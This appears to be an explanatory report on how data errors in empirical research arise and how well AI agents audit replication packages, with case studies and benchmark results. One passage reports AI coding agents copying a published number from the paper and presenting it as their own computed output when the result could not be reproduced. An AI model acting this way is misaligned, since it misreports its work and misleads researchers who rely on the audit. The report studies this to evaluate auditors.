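# Can AI research assistants reliably catch data errors in empirical work?

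## What data errors are and how an audit is scored

In most empirical research, researchers collect or download data, write code that cleans the data and fits a statistical model, and copy the output into a paper. A data error is a mistake in the data or code that makes a number mean something different from what the study says it means. Examples include a column of rainfall in inches that the paper describes as millimetres, and a table of fifty states that has lost seven of them. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to see, since referees usually read the paper without its data or code.

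AI systems can now read a paper, open its data, run its code and list what looks wrong. In principle, they could do this for every study with public files. How far researchers can rely on these lists depends on what share of the real errors the system finds and what share of the errors it reports are real. The same question arises for research done by AI agents, including AI safety research, where perhaps no person has looked at the data.

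### The files an auditor works from

A dataset is a table with a row for each thing observed (a person, a county, a day) and a column for each quantity. Each column has a name, such as "rain", and a list of values, but the file often doesn't give the unit. The unit may be in the paper or in a codebook, a separate document that explains the columns, or it may be known only to whoever built the table.

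Analysis code is the program that turns the dataset into the paper's results, usually in a language such as Stata, R or Python. It tends to have two parts. Cleaning code takes the raw files, converts units, joins tables and saves a tidy dataset. Estimation code then runs the regressions on that dataset. Unit, timezone and merge errors mostly arise during cleaning, but authors often don't publish their cleaning code.

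A replication package is the published data and code that let others rerun the analysis. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) asks for the raw data, the analysis data, the code for cleaning and analysis, and a README with instructions for every step. Each variable should have a meaningful name or description, or an entry in a codebook. Authors with confidential data may withhold the data but not the cleaning code. With the full package, an auditor can trace a number from the published table back to the raw file, but with only the analysis dataset, the auditor can trace it no further than the output of the cleaning code.

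A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools repeatedly. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command until the task is done. An AI auditor is a language-model agent that reads a study's paper, data and code, runs the code, and reports suspected errors. Agents can also assist authors, and the AEA Data Editor's *AEA Replication Package Preparation* already provides instructions for agents that help authors put together a replication package for the Association's journals.

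### Unit errors

A unit error is a value recorded or read in the wrong unit, scale or sign. The amount of harm depends on whether the error affects a whole column or only part of it.

Suppose a study regresses crop yield on rainfall and, with correct data, finds that each extra millimetre of rain adds 0.010 tonnes per hectare, with a standard error of 0.0025. The t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, is 4. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the t-statistic is beyond about 1.96 in either direction, so this one passes easily. Now suppose the column really holds inches. An inch is 25.4 millimetres, so every value is 25.4 times too small. The regression slope is

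b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is rainfall, y is yield and the bars mark averages. Dividing every x by 25.4 divides the top of the fraction by 25.4 and the bottom by 25.4 squared, so the slope comes out 25.4 times too large, at 0.254. The standard error is s / √Σ(x − x̄)², where s measures the scatter of the points around the fitted line. That scatter has not changed, because the line runs through the same points on a squeezed axis. The standard error therefore also grows by 25.4, to 0.0635, and the t-statistic is still 4.

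If a rainfall column labelled in millimetres actually holds inches, a linear regression still gives the right p-value and fit, but the rainfall coefficient is 25.4 times too large. Someone who knows crops will notice that a millimetre of rain cannot add a quarter of a tonne per hectare, but someone who looks only at the significance stars will miss the error. Reversing a variable's sign flips both its coefficient and its t-statistic, so the result looks just as strong but points in the wrong direction. If the study uses the logarithm of rainfall, the unit error doesn't change even the coefficient, since log(x/25.4) is log(x) minus a constant, which only changes the intercept. The error can affect more of the results if the code compares the column with a fixed threshold. For example, if the code defines a wet year as one with more than 500 millimetres of rain and the column holds inches,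 it will find no wet years.

An error in only some of the rows does more damage. Suppose four fields received 100, 200, 300 and 400 millimetres of rain and yielded 2, 3, 4 and 5 tonnes per hectare. The slope of yield on rain is 0.01. If the last weather station reports in inches, its 400 enters the file as 15.7 and the slope becomes −0.0017, so rain appears to harm the crop. One bad row in four is an exaggeration, but the same kind of error also biases the estimate in a large file, and the direction of the bias depends on which rows are wrong. The damage is worst when the unit differs between the groups being compared. If the clinics that received a treatment weigh their patients in pounds and the others use kilograms, the estimated effect of the treatment includes the difference in units.

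### Timezone errors

A timezone error assigns times or places to the wrong time zone, which puts events in the wrong hour or day. Computer systems commonly record events in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of US Eastern Standard Time. An event at 21:30 on a Friday in New York in January therefore has the timestamp 02:30 on Saturday. An analyst who reads that timestamp as local time moves the event to Saturday, along with everything else that happened from 19:00 onwards that Friday.

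Suppose a city normally has one traffic accident every hour, and a driving ban on a single Saturday prevents all of them. The true daily counts for Friday, Saturday and Sunday are 24, 0 and 24. The misread stamps move five accidents from Friday evening to Saturday, and Sunday does not get the five it would normally receive from Saturday evening. The counts become 24, 5 and 19. The ban now seems to have prevented 19 accidents on Saturday instead of 24, and a researcher could easily mistake the dip on Sunday for a lasting effect. The three-day total is still 48, so checking it would not expose the error.

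In summer the gap shrinks to four hours and the cut-off moves to 20:00, so in a study covering a full year the error changes size twice. Code that puts every American record on Eastern time causes the same kind of error, because it gives the wrong date to anything that happens in California after 21:00.

### Merge errors

Studies often combine tables, such as incomes from one source and unemployment rates from another. Software joins them by pairing rows that have the same value in a key, a column that both tables share. A merge error is a faulty join that drops, duplicates or mismatches rows.

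A small formatting difference in US state codes can drop states from an analysis. Each state has a two-digit number, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *American National Standards Institute (ANSI) Codes for States* lists California as 06. PSID's *FIPS State Codes*, the list for a long-running household survey at the University of Michigan, lists it as 6. Both are correct, but a file that stores the codes as numbers drops the leading zero. When an analyst converts the number 6 to text to compare it with the other table, it becomes "6", which does not match "06". Seven states have codes that begin with zero: Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado and Connecticut. A join that keeps only matching rows therefore returns 43 of the 50 states. A join that keeps every row leaves blanks for those seven, but regression commands generally skip rows with blanks, so the estimate is the same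 with either join. The loss is not random, since it includes California, the most populous state.

Researchers run into this problem and ask for help with it. In a forum thread, *Reading IPUMS USA in R*, a user of IPUMS, a large archive of census and survey records, asked why Alabama's state code had changed from 01 to 1. The answer was that IPUMS treats the code as a number, so leading zeros generally disappear on loading and the user has to restore them. In another thread, *Merge IPUMS with CDC County Fips*, a single line of Stata fixes the problem by padding the state code to two digits and the county code to three before joining them.

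An analyst can notice lost rows by counting, but mismatched rows are harder to catch. The blog Election Updates warned users about a federal file of 2010 voter registration data that stored these codes as numbers. The first two digits of each code are meant to identify the state, but the lines the post reproduces show Alaska's code as 200000000, without its leading zero. Anyone who takes the first two digits gets 20, the code for Kansas. Alaska's 560,146 active voters would then be counted as Kansans, with no row missing.

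A join can also create rows. If one table lists a household twice, each of its members appears twice in the result. Doubling every row leaves a regression coefficient unchanged but shrinks the usual standard error by a factor of about √2. A t-statistic of 1.5 then becomes 2.1, which passes the usual threshold for significance even though the data contain no new observations.

### Why rerunning the code does not reveal them

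Unlike a missing file or a misspelled variable name, the errors in the examples above would not stop a program with an error message. Dividing by inches is ordinary arithmetic, 02:30 on Saturday is a valid time, and a join that returns 43 rows is a valid join.

Reproduction does not help either. It means getting a study's published numbers again from its own data and checking that they match, but the same data and code produced both sets of numbers. If the rainfall column is mistakenly in inches, the original run and the rerun both give 0.254, and the study passes. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues write in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Nature, 2026) that successful reproduction shows that authors reported their results precisely, but that precisely reported results can still be wrong, for reasons that include coding errors.

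Journals that check replication packages acknowledge the limits of their checks. At the Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*, advanced PhD students supervised by a data editor run the authors' code and compare the output with the paper, normally within two weeks. The Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that these checks "do not evaluate coding errors", nor gaps between what the code should do and what it does. When authors are allowed to submit simulated data to keep their real data private, the students can confirm only that the code produces all the tables, regardless of the numbers in them. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that data editors at the leading journals it studied also run the code and compare the output, but do not look for coding errors.

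A failed reproduction also does not prove that the data are wrong. One team in that project ran a study's original code on a different version of R and could no longer reproduce about half of the study's main claims. The cause was a change in how R generates random numbers by default, introduced in version 3.6.0.

Auditing is different because the auditor compares each number with what the paper says it means. This requires information from outside the code, such as a codebook, a known range for rainfall, the hours when accidents usually happen, or the expected number of states. Rewriting the analysis from scratch is a partial substitute. A second programmer may not repeat the first one's mistake, but rewriting won't reveal a wrong column label that both programmers trust. Some of the teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project rewrote analyses, either in another programming language or without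 looking at the original code. Across 23 such exercises, they found major differences for three studies and minor ones for ten.

A reproduction also has a natural end, when the numbers match or fail to match, whereas an audit stops when the auditor runs out of time or ideas. A short list of findings could mean that the study has few errors or that the auditor missed many, so judging auditors requires a scoring method.

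### Recall and precision

An audit is scored mainly on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the auditor reports. Precision is the share of the auditor's reports that are real errors. Suppose a set of replication packages contains 40 real errors, and an auditor reports 50 errors, 30 of which are real. The auditor's recall is 75% (30 of 40), and its precision is 60% (30 of 50).

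| | Real error | Not an error |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reported it | 30 | 20 |
| Auditor did not report it | 10 | no count |

Recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The last cell has no count because nobody can list everything in a study that is correct and that the auditor didn't flag.

Precision and recall have to be read together, because an auditor can get perfect recall by flagging every line of code, or perfect precision by reporting one obvious error and missing the other 39. Both measures also count all errors equally, although a reversed treatment variable is more serious than a mislabelled footnote variable.

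Precision is easier to measure than recall. Measuring precision means checking the 50 reports, which is tedious but possible. Measuring recall requires knowing about the ten errors the auditor missed, and nobody knows about those in an ordinary published study. Researchers therefore test auditors on studies whose errors have already been found, or they plant errors themselves so that they know the full list in advance.

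### How common the errors are

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If we now count by study, an auditor might flag three quarters of faulty studies and mistakenly flag a quarter of sound ones. Among 100 studies of which 24 are faulty, it raises 18 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about half its alarms are correct. If only 4 of the 100 are faulty, the same auditor raises 3 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so only one alarm in nine is correct.

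The figure of 24 in 100 comes from a paper by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Nature in April 2026. They had independent teams reproduce and test 110 published studies, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. About 85% were computationally reproducible, meaning that a team could get the published results from the authors' data and code, even if it first had to repair a file path or install missing software. Yet the teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, or about 24%. The rate was 26% in economics and 16% in political science, perhaps because economists' packages contain more lines of code.

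Errors in control variables were the most common, appearing in ten articles. Eight articles had errors in the sample, five in the main explanatory variable and four in the outcome. The rest involved estimation, inference and other matters. Not all errors changed a study's conclusions. The major ones included large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations, and the use of a different estimator from the one reported in the article. Brodeur told The New York Times (2026) that "sometimes the coding errors are crazy". He and his colleagues did not sort the errors into unit, timezone and merge errors, so the frequency of each is unknown.

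The 26 cases look solid. According to Brodeur and colleagues' supplement, the teams and the original authors settled every dispute over whether a coding error was present, although they sometimes disagreed about how much it mattered. Precision was therefore high, but recall is doubtful, and the paper says the figure is probably an underestimate. Teams may have missed errors, and many had no raw data or cleaning code to inspect. The paper puts the share of packages with both at about 30% in one passage and about 45% in another. On either figure, most teams could not fully check the stage where units are converted and tables are joined. Effort also varied widely, averaging 13 working days per study with a standard deviation of 24.

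The studies in the sample all appeared in 2022 or 2023 in twelve leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Of the 110 reports, 83 came from "replication games", one-day events where small teams work on a paper they have usually picked from a shortlist of about five in their own field. The other 27 came through researchers whom the project's board had recommended. Only 3.6% of teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted its main results, while about 45% cited its methods. Studies with public data are over-represented, and finance and international economics are under-represented. Brodeur and colleagues call the sample highly selective and say its reproducibility rate might be an optimistic upper bound. The effect of selection on the error rate is less clear, because leading journals may attract more careful authors but also publish long, complicated analyses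 with more opportunities for mistakes.

Miske and colleagues give some idea of the literature beyond those twelve journals. They drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences. Of the papers they could test, just over half reproduced precisely and a little under three quarters reproduced at least approximately. They did not count coding errors, and no human or machine could have done so for most of the 600 papers, because only about a quarter had data available.

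## How known data errors were found

Outside researchers found two recent errors by working with the original authors' data or code, and they left a good account of how they did it. One was a reversed sign in a study of clock changes and health, and the other was a currency mistake in a study of climate change and economic growth. Both studies appeared in leading journals and made news around the world.

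### A reversed sign in a study of clock changes

On 15 September 2025, Lara Weed and Jamie Zeitzer of Stanford University published a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). They compared permanent standard time, permanent daylight saving time, and the current twice-yearly clock changes in the United States, and found permanent standard time best. Stanford University (2025) announced that permanent standard time would prevent about 300,000 cases of stroke a year and result in 2.6 million fewer people with obesity, and that permanent daylight saving time would achieve about two thirds of that.

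These estimates rest on a model of the body clock. Weed and Zeitzer assumed the same daily routine in every county, with work from nine to five on weekdays, fixed indoor light at work and in the evening, and daylight the rest of the time. For each day of the year, the model calculated how far the light would shift a resident's body clock. Weed and Zeitzer then added up the daily shifts, ignoring their direction, to get a county's yearly "circadian burden", and compared it with the county's actual disease rates.

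The burden depends on where a county lies in its time zone. Each zone has a reference meridian, a line of longitude where the sun is highest at about noon standard time. West of that line the sun runs late by the clock, and east of it the sun runs early. Since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, the difference in hours is

offset = (county's longitude − meridian's longitude) / 15

where western longitudes are negative. Detroit is at about −83 degrees and the meridian for Eastern time is at −75, so Detroit's offset is −8/15 of an hour. The sun there runs about 32 minutes late.

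Weed and Zeitzer's code divided by −15 instead of 15, which reversed the sign of each county's time offset. Detroit's offset became +32 minutes instead of −32, so the model put its sunrise more than an hour too early. An offset of +32 minutes would be right for a point at 67 degrees west, which at Detroit's latitude is in the Atlantic Ocean. Amarillo, in the Texas Panhandle, was given the sunlight of North Carolina. The error was small for counties close to their time zone's meridian.

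The disease rates, however, still belonged to the real counties, so the study compared Detroit's disease rates with the daylight at a point in the ocean. A merge on the wrong key would have had much the same effect. Counting rows would not have exposed the mistake, because every county still had a burden and a disease rate. Looking for strange values would not have exposed it either, because 32 minutes is an ordinary offset.

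José María Martín-Olalla and Jorge Mira, physicists at the universities of Seville and Santiago de Compostela, eventually found the error, but they had missed it the first time. In April 2026 PNAS published their letter, *The sum of absolute circadian shifts* (Martín-Olalla and Mira, 2026), in which they objected to the way the study measured burden. They cited lines 192 and 193 of one script, which add up the shifts without their signs, but missed the faulty division in line 41 of the same script. They had also run the script, but the example in their letter was San Francisco, which is only 2.5 degrees west of its meridian. The sign error moves the sun there by about 20 minutes, so it was harder to notice.

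At that stage, they objected that the daily shifts were tiny, never more than ten minutes except at the clock changes, and looked like noise from a model that runs in five-minute steps. In *Reply to Erren et al. and Martin-Olalla and Mira*, Weed and Zeitzer (2026) answered that the critics had mistaken the model's time grid for noise. They added that they had deliberately ignored the direction of the shifts because advances and delays cancel out in anyone whose body clock keeps to a 24-hour day. Neither side mentioned the sign of the offset.

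After reading this reply, the two physicists grew curious and ran the whole model. It took several days to work through 3,108 counties, and meanwhile they reread the code and found the error. In *Methodological guidelines for circadian modeling of Daylight Saving Time*, Martín-Olalla and Mira (2026) write that they had overlooked it before because they trusted the script's comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers. One comment correctly read "brighter earlier in the east", but the instruction that went with it did the opposite. Recognizing this required no outside knowledge except that the sun rises in the east. They confirmed the error by checking the light that the model assigned to western places, where mornings were too bright and evenings too dark.

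They posted their finding on 19 June 2026, nine months after the study came out. They say they found the error by reading and used Google's Gemini, a language model, to help with grammar and clarity.

Weed accepted the correction and reran the model. *Two Seconds per Day* (2026), a follow-up to the critique, gives the national averages that she sent, in hours of burden per person per year:

| Clock policy | Before | After |
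|---|---|---|
| Permanent standard time | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Permanent daylight saving time | 19.6 | 19.4 |
| Changing twice a year | 20.9 | 21.0 |

The three policies still rank in the same order, as Weed pointed out. But the advantage of permanent standard time over permanent daylight saving time has shrunk from 1.1 hours a year to 0.2, or about two seconds a day. The gap between changing the clocks and not changing them is still nearly two hours. Martín-Olalla attributes that gap to the method, which adds up shifts without their signs, so the clock changes themselves contribute about two hours.

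The two sides also disagree about how much of the study is still valid. According to Europa Press' *Los físicos Jorge Mira y José Mª Martín alertan de un "error"* (2026), the Stanford researchers published a response that admits the error but plays it down, while Martín-Olalla holds that the results have no empirical support until the researchers redo all the calculations. He and Mira seem to be right about this, although they are not neutral, since they regard the seasonal clock change as a reasonable compromise. The order of the national averages held up, but those averages involve no health data, so they can't support the claims about strokes or obesity. Those claims depend on matching each county's burden with its own disease rates, and the sign error broke that match.

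### Uzbekistan in a study of climate and growth

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published a study in Nature that used data for regions within 83 countries to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by the middle of the century than it would be without further climate change, and 62% lower by 2100 with high emissions.

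The second figure attracted attention because it was about three times as large as earlier estimates. Solomon Hsiang of Stanford, who led the group that found the error, told the news agency AFP that "most people think that 20 percent is a very big number", as Jacob (2025) reports in *Major climate-GDP study under review after facing challenge*. In the published review file, one of Nature's reviewers called the analysis well explained and fairly convincing but found it hard to believe such large results. The reviewer approved the paper after some discussion with the authors.

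Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, tried to replicate the results. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, they removed one country at a time and recalculated the projections. Removing almost any country barely changed the projections, but removing Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23% and the loss by 2050 from 19% to 6%.

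This test requires no knowledge of the subject. In the earlier rainfall example, one weather station reported in inches, and the slope of yield on rain across the four fields came out slightly negative. The slope stays negative if we drop any one of the three good fields, but it jumps to the correct value of +0.01 if we drop the faulty fourth field, which is reason to look more closely at that field.

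Hsiang's group then looked at the figures for Uzbekistan, which showed the economy losing almost 90% of its output in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. In World Bank figures for the past 40 years, the country's annual growth ranges from -0.2% to 7.7%.

One country out of 83 could matter this much because a regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data points. If growth normally varies by about 3 percentage points from year to year, a swing of 90 points is 30 times as large, and its square is 900 times as large. A few such values can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, and the regression will fit the swings to whatever weather those regions had at the time.

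The cause was a unit error. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces it to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which came from United Nations reports. Economists convert incomes into dollars using either the market exchange rate or purchasing power parity, a rate that accounts for price differences between countries. Whoever prepared the Uzbek data converted the UN figures back into local currency at the market rate when they should have used purchasing power parity.

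An example with invented numbers shows how large this error can be. Suppose people in a region earn 100,000 units of local currency. A bank charges 50 units for a dollar, but goods that cost a dollar in the United States cost only 5 units locally. At purchasing power parity, the income is $20,000. Converting that $20,000 back at the bank's rate gives 1,000,000 units, ten times the original income. Uzbekistan's figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency and did not have this problem, so the series dropped sharply where the two sources met, although the economy had not. PIK's explanation accounts for the collapse in 2000 but not the jumps in 2010.

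Nature had already corrected a simpler error in the same paper in July 2024. Some rows of data had appeared as decimals instead of percentage points, a difference of a factor of 100 (Retraction Watch, 2025). The correction did not fix the Uzbek figures. In November 2024 the journal added an editor's note about problems with the data and methods. Hsiang's group published their critique on 6 August 2025, almost 16 months after the original study. By then the World Bank, the US government and other institutions had used the study's analysis or data in their financial planning.

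Kotz and colleagues published a revised analysis on the same day. In PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025), they put the mid-century loss at 17% instead of 19% and maintained that the core findings held. They had corrected the Uzbek data and also changed the model. They removed growth figures that compared years from different sources, and added a term to absorb economic trends unrelated to climate. They also allowed for neighbouring regions tending to have good and bad years together, which widened the likely range of losses from 11–29% to 6–31%.

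Hsiang accused the researchers of changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer they wanted. PIK replies that every change responded to a problem the critics raised. It also reports that removing Uzbekistan from the new model moves the estimate less than before and leaves it within the main range of uncertainty.

Some of the changes are easy to defend. Dropping growth figures that straddle two sources guards against the kind of mistake that had happened. But PIK gives a single figure, 17%, for the combined effect of correcting the data and adding the new controls. To judge how much damage the data error did, we would need to know how far the original estimate would have fallen if the authors had corrected only the Uzbek data, and we can't work that out from the combined figure.

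A second critique came from Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself. He argued that the original study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that its results were not statistically significant after a proper correction. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision did not resolve the problem because it ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors respond that these correlations fade with distance.

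Nature retracted the study on 3 December 2025, more than 19 months after publishing it, because the changes were too large for a correction. The authors agreed to the retraction. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they and the institute take full responsibility for the oversight and say they will submit a new version for peer review.

### Errors in shared data, and errors that authors find themselves

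Retracting a paper does not correct a dataset that other people use. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, a later study, takes regional incomes from the DOSE dataset. It replaces the regional figures for Uzbekistan with national ones because of the problems that Hsiang's group had pointed out. Anyone who uses a shared dataset without knowing about its errors will repeat them.

This happened with a record of ancient sea temperatures from Ocean Drilling Program Site 882, in the north-west Pacific. Researchers estimate the temperatures from alkenones, fats that certain algae produce in proportions that vary with the warmth of the water. There are two common ways to turn the proportions into an index, and their names differ by a single mark: UK37 and UK'37. The first takes account of a third kind of alkenone that the second leaves out. Suppose a sample contains 40 parts of the alkenone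 with two double bonds, 50 parts of the one with three and 10 parts of the one with four. Then

UK'37 = 40 / (40 + 50) = 0.44

UK37 = (40 − 10) / (40 + 50 + 10) = 0.30

Both values are believable for either index. In the usual conversion, UK'37 rises by about 0.033 per degree, so reading the 0.30 as UK'37 would make the sea seem more than four degrees too cold.

Novak, Caballero-Gill, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting a systematic bias in an ocean drilling project site 882 alkenone...*, report that the 2005 table in PANGAEA, a public data archive, labeled UK37 values as UK'37. Before their correction in July 2026, several research groups had applied the UK'37 conversion to the table and obtained inaccurate temperatures, in papers published from 2019 to 2025. Novak and colleagues also compared the record with newer measurements from the same site and one nearby, and found a separate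 error caused by a laboratory method that had exaggerated the range of temperatures.

Authors sometimes find their own mistakes, but they have less reason to describe how. In June 2025 Solomon Gebrechorkos, Simon Dadson and colleagues published a study in Nature of "atmospheric thirst", the amount of water that the air draws out of soil, rivers and lakes. They reported that it had made droughts around the world about 40% more severe. Nature published an expression of concern in May 2026 and retracted the paper on 2 September. Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on 'atmospheric thirst' for calculation errors* reports that the code had misread dates when selecting part of the data. The authors had also used values from an earlier version of their evaporation model in one figure, and had calculated global averages without weighting grid cells by area, although cells on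 a regular latitude-longitude grid get smaller towards the poles.

Gebrechorkos expects the corrected figure to be slightly lower than 40% and says that the conclusion stands. The authors plan to submit a revised paper. In their explanation, published by Retraction Watch, they describe the coding error but not how they found it, so other auditors can't learn from their method. Two reviewers examined the paper before publication, but none of their questions concerned the problems that led to its retraction.

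### Which clues the files contain

An impossible value is the easiest clue to find. Anyone with the climate study's data could have listed the largest yearly changes, and Uzbekistan would have been at or near the top. A real war or an oil discovery can also cause an enormous swing, so someone would still have had to look into each entry. The files would have given enough reason to suspect an error in Uzbekistan's numbers, but correcting them required going back to the UN reports and working out which dollars they used.

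However, faulty files often contain no impossible values. Every offset in the clock study and every index value in the Site 882 record was possible.

An analyst can also use the files alone to find one influential unit, such as a country whose removal changes the whole result. With 83 countries, this takes 83 extra runs of the model. Influence doesn't prove that the data are wrong, since the country may really have had unusual weather. The method also works only when the error is confined to a small part of the data. In the clock study, the sign was wrong for every county, so leaving out one county at a time would have shown a stable result and falsely reassured the analyst.

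A broken geographical pattern exposed the error in the clock study. The public code and the counties' locations contained all the evidence, but the final table of results did not show it. Martín-Olalla and Mira had to check whether an intermediate quantity, the brightness at a given hour, changed in the right direction from east to west. Europa Press reports that Martín-Olalla criticized the authors for paying too little attention to such intermediate results. A similar check works for errors in time. If a file of city traffic shows the morning rush at one o'clock, the clock is probably wrong. Besides the files, these checks require only a little general knowledge, which an educated person or a language model would not have to look up. The difficulty lies in thinking to make the comparison, and two physicists with a professional interest in time zones read the script once without doing so.

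Disagreement with an outside source cannot be detected from the files alone. Hsiang's group needed the World Bank's figures to show that Uzbekistan's economy had not collapsed in 2000. An outside source was even more important for Site 882, where neither the numbers nor the label looked odd. To discover that the label was wrong, someone would need the original measurements, a description of how the index had been calculated, or an independent record from the same place. An auditor with only the archived table can do little except ask for more documents.

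Recognizing a surprising result also requires outside knowledge, in this case of what other researchers have found. A surprising result prompted the investigation of the climate study, but it is a weak clue because it may be a discovery. The reviewer at Nature had the same doubt as Hsiang but let the paper through, while Hsiang's group went on to examine the data in detail. Surprise also doesn't help catch errors that move a result closer to what researchers expect. If the error in the Uzbek figures had lowered an estimate from 62% to a familiar 20%, Hsiang's group would have had less reason to check it.

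## How an AI agent audits data and code

Automatic checks of a study work in five main ways. They apply fixed rules to the files, rerun the authors' code, compare the paper with the code, rewrite the analysis from the paper's description, or look up values in outside sources. An AI auditor can do all five in one session, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, and each misses different kinds of errors.

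### Applying fixed rules

Some checks don't require a language model. For example, Metacheck, a program for checking scientific papers, has a module that tests whether shared data and code produce a paper's results. The user uploads a paper as a PDF or points the program to a folder of data and code (The 20% Statistician, *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*, 2026). The module looks for common faults, such as files the code loads but the authors never shared, file paths that exist only on an author's computer, and libraries the code uses without loading them. It also runs the scripts, checks whether they produce the numbers in the paper, and writes a report.

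A stranger's script can delete files or send them over the internet, so Metacheck can run each script in a container, a closed-off environment on the user's computer. The container has no internet connection, holds only a copy of the study's files, and by default stops each script after ten minutes.

The developers demonstrate the module on two versions of a small classroom experiment in which students named the ink colour of printed words and reported how many seconds they took. In one version, the code computes every number in the text. The other has deliberate faults: the results are typed in by hand, the shared data include a value that the authors dropped from their analysis, the code for some results is missing, and the script crashes before the last analysis. All of these can be checked for with a fixed rule, because each one either stops the script or leaves a number that the code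 does not produce.

Scienceverse, the project behind Metacheck, aims to keep any use of AI in such tools minimal and optional. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but they find only what someone has written a rule for. Statcheck, an older program that recalculates reported statistics, often misses results not written in strict American Psychological Association style, according to *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*. Rules about files and numbers also can't establish what the numbers mean. If the students had reported tenths of a second and the paper called them seconds, every number in the text would still match the output. To catch this, someone would have to add a rule about how long people take to name a colour.

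### Rerunning the authors' code

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built a workflow that reruns a study's code and compares the output with the published tables. A language model, Claude, directs the work, interprets error messages and chooses repairs. Ordinary code does all the calculations, so the same files always give the same numbers.

The workflow first finds the link to the replication package in the paper and downloads the files. It then repairs file paths, installs missing software, runs all the code and records every regression coefficient in the output. A model that can read images extracts the coefficients from the paper's regression tables. The workflow rounds each computed coefficient to the number of decimals in the paper and checks whether the two are equal, so an output of −0.98417 would match a published −0.984. One paper, on vote buying in Colombia, had 25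 scripts and 35 published coefficients. The workflow matched 31 of the coefficients in under four minutes. The other four depended on a survey file missing from the public package.

Xu and Yang ran this workflow on 384 papers published from 2010 to 2025 in three leading political science journals. No replication package existed for 109 papers, and restricted data prevented reproduction of another 24. As of the March 2026 version of their paper, the workflow had fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 (94.4%), meaning that it matched every coefficient in the main regression tables.

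These results show that agents can now do most of the work of rerunning code, but the workflow found few errors in the studies. Xu and Yang attribute most of the 14 failures to missing files or the workflow's difficulty in reconstructing a table, and only one to code that ran but gave different values from the paper. They also left out figures and tables of descriptive statistics, where unit errors can be easier to spot. An average rainfall of 30 millimetres a year in a farming region looks much stranger than a regression coefficient estimated from the same data.

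In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) processed 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). This project was larger than Xu and Yang's and found far more mismatches, but the results are compatible because Xu and Yang looked at a different field and counted only coefficients in the main text. The comparison shows that the success rate depends heavily on which numbers an auditor compares.

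Agents can also do the whole job without a fixed workflow. In June 2026, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested this in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, using SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In each task, the agent must obtain a particular result from an anonymized replication package. For 211 of the tasks, the researchers had run the code by hand three times and obtained identical results. The other ten lack the necessary data or code, so the correct answer is that the result can't be reproduced.

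| Agent and model | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% |

A year earlier, the best agent in *REPRO-Bench* (2025) reached only 36.6% accuracy on a related task, judging how reproducible social science papers are.

Claude Code and Codex both recognized all ten impossible tasks, in which the requested number couldn't be computed, when they had only the data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the failure is serious for auditing, because an auditor has to read the paper to know what the numbers should mean, and presenting a published number as its own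 output doesn't verify that number.

Even a perfect rerun repeats every error in the data and code, as the rainfall example showed.

### Comparing the paper with the code

An agent can also read the code and check whether it does what the authors say. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, describe such a tool at the World Bank. It is a "skill", a fixed set of instructions that an agent follows in the same order each time. It includes more than 60 checks, taken from the checklists that colleagues used to review each other's code. The agent reads the code and its documentation but does not open the data or run anything. It lists its findings by severity, with the exact lines, and the researcher decides what to change.

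One command the skill flags is Stata's many-to-many merge. Suppose a household has two members, Ana and Ben, in one table and two loans in another. The command pairs members with loans by row order, so Ana may end up with Ben's loan. The skill also flags a command that keeps only the first row for each identifier, and code that calculates a different kind of standard error from the one named in the comment above it. Singh and colleagues planted these three errors in a small artificial package, and the agent found all three. This is weak evidence, because the skill's instructions cover exactly such errors.

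An agent could have caught the sign error in the clock study by reading the code, because the code didn't match its comment. However, an agent that never opens the data can only warn that a many-to-many merge is risky. The merge does no harm if no household appears twice in either table, but the agent would have to count how often each identifier appears to check this.

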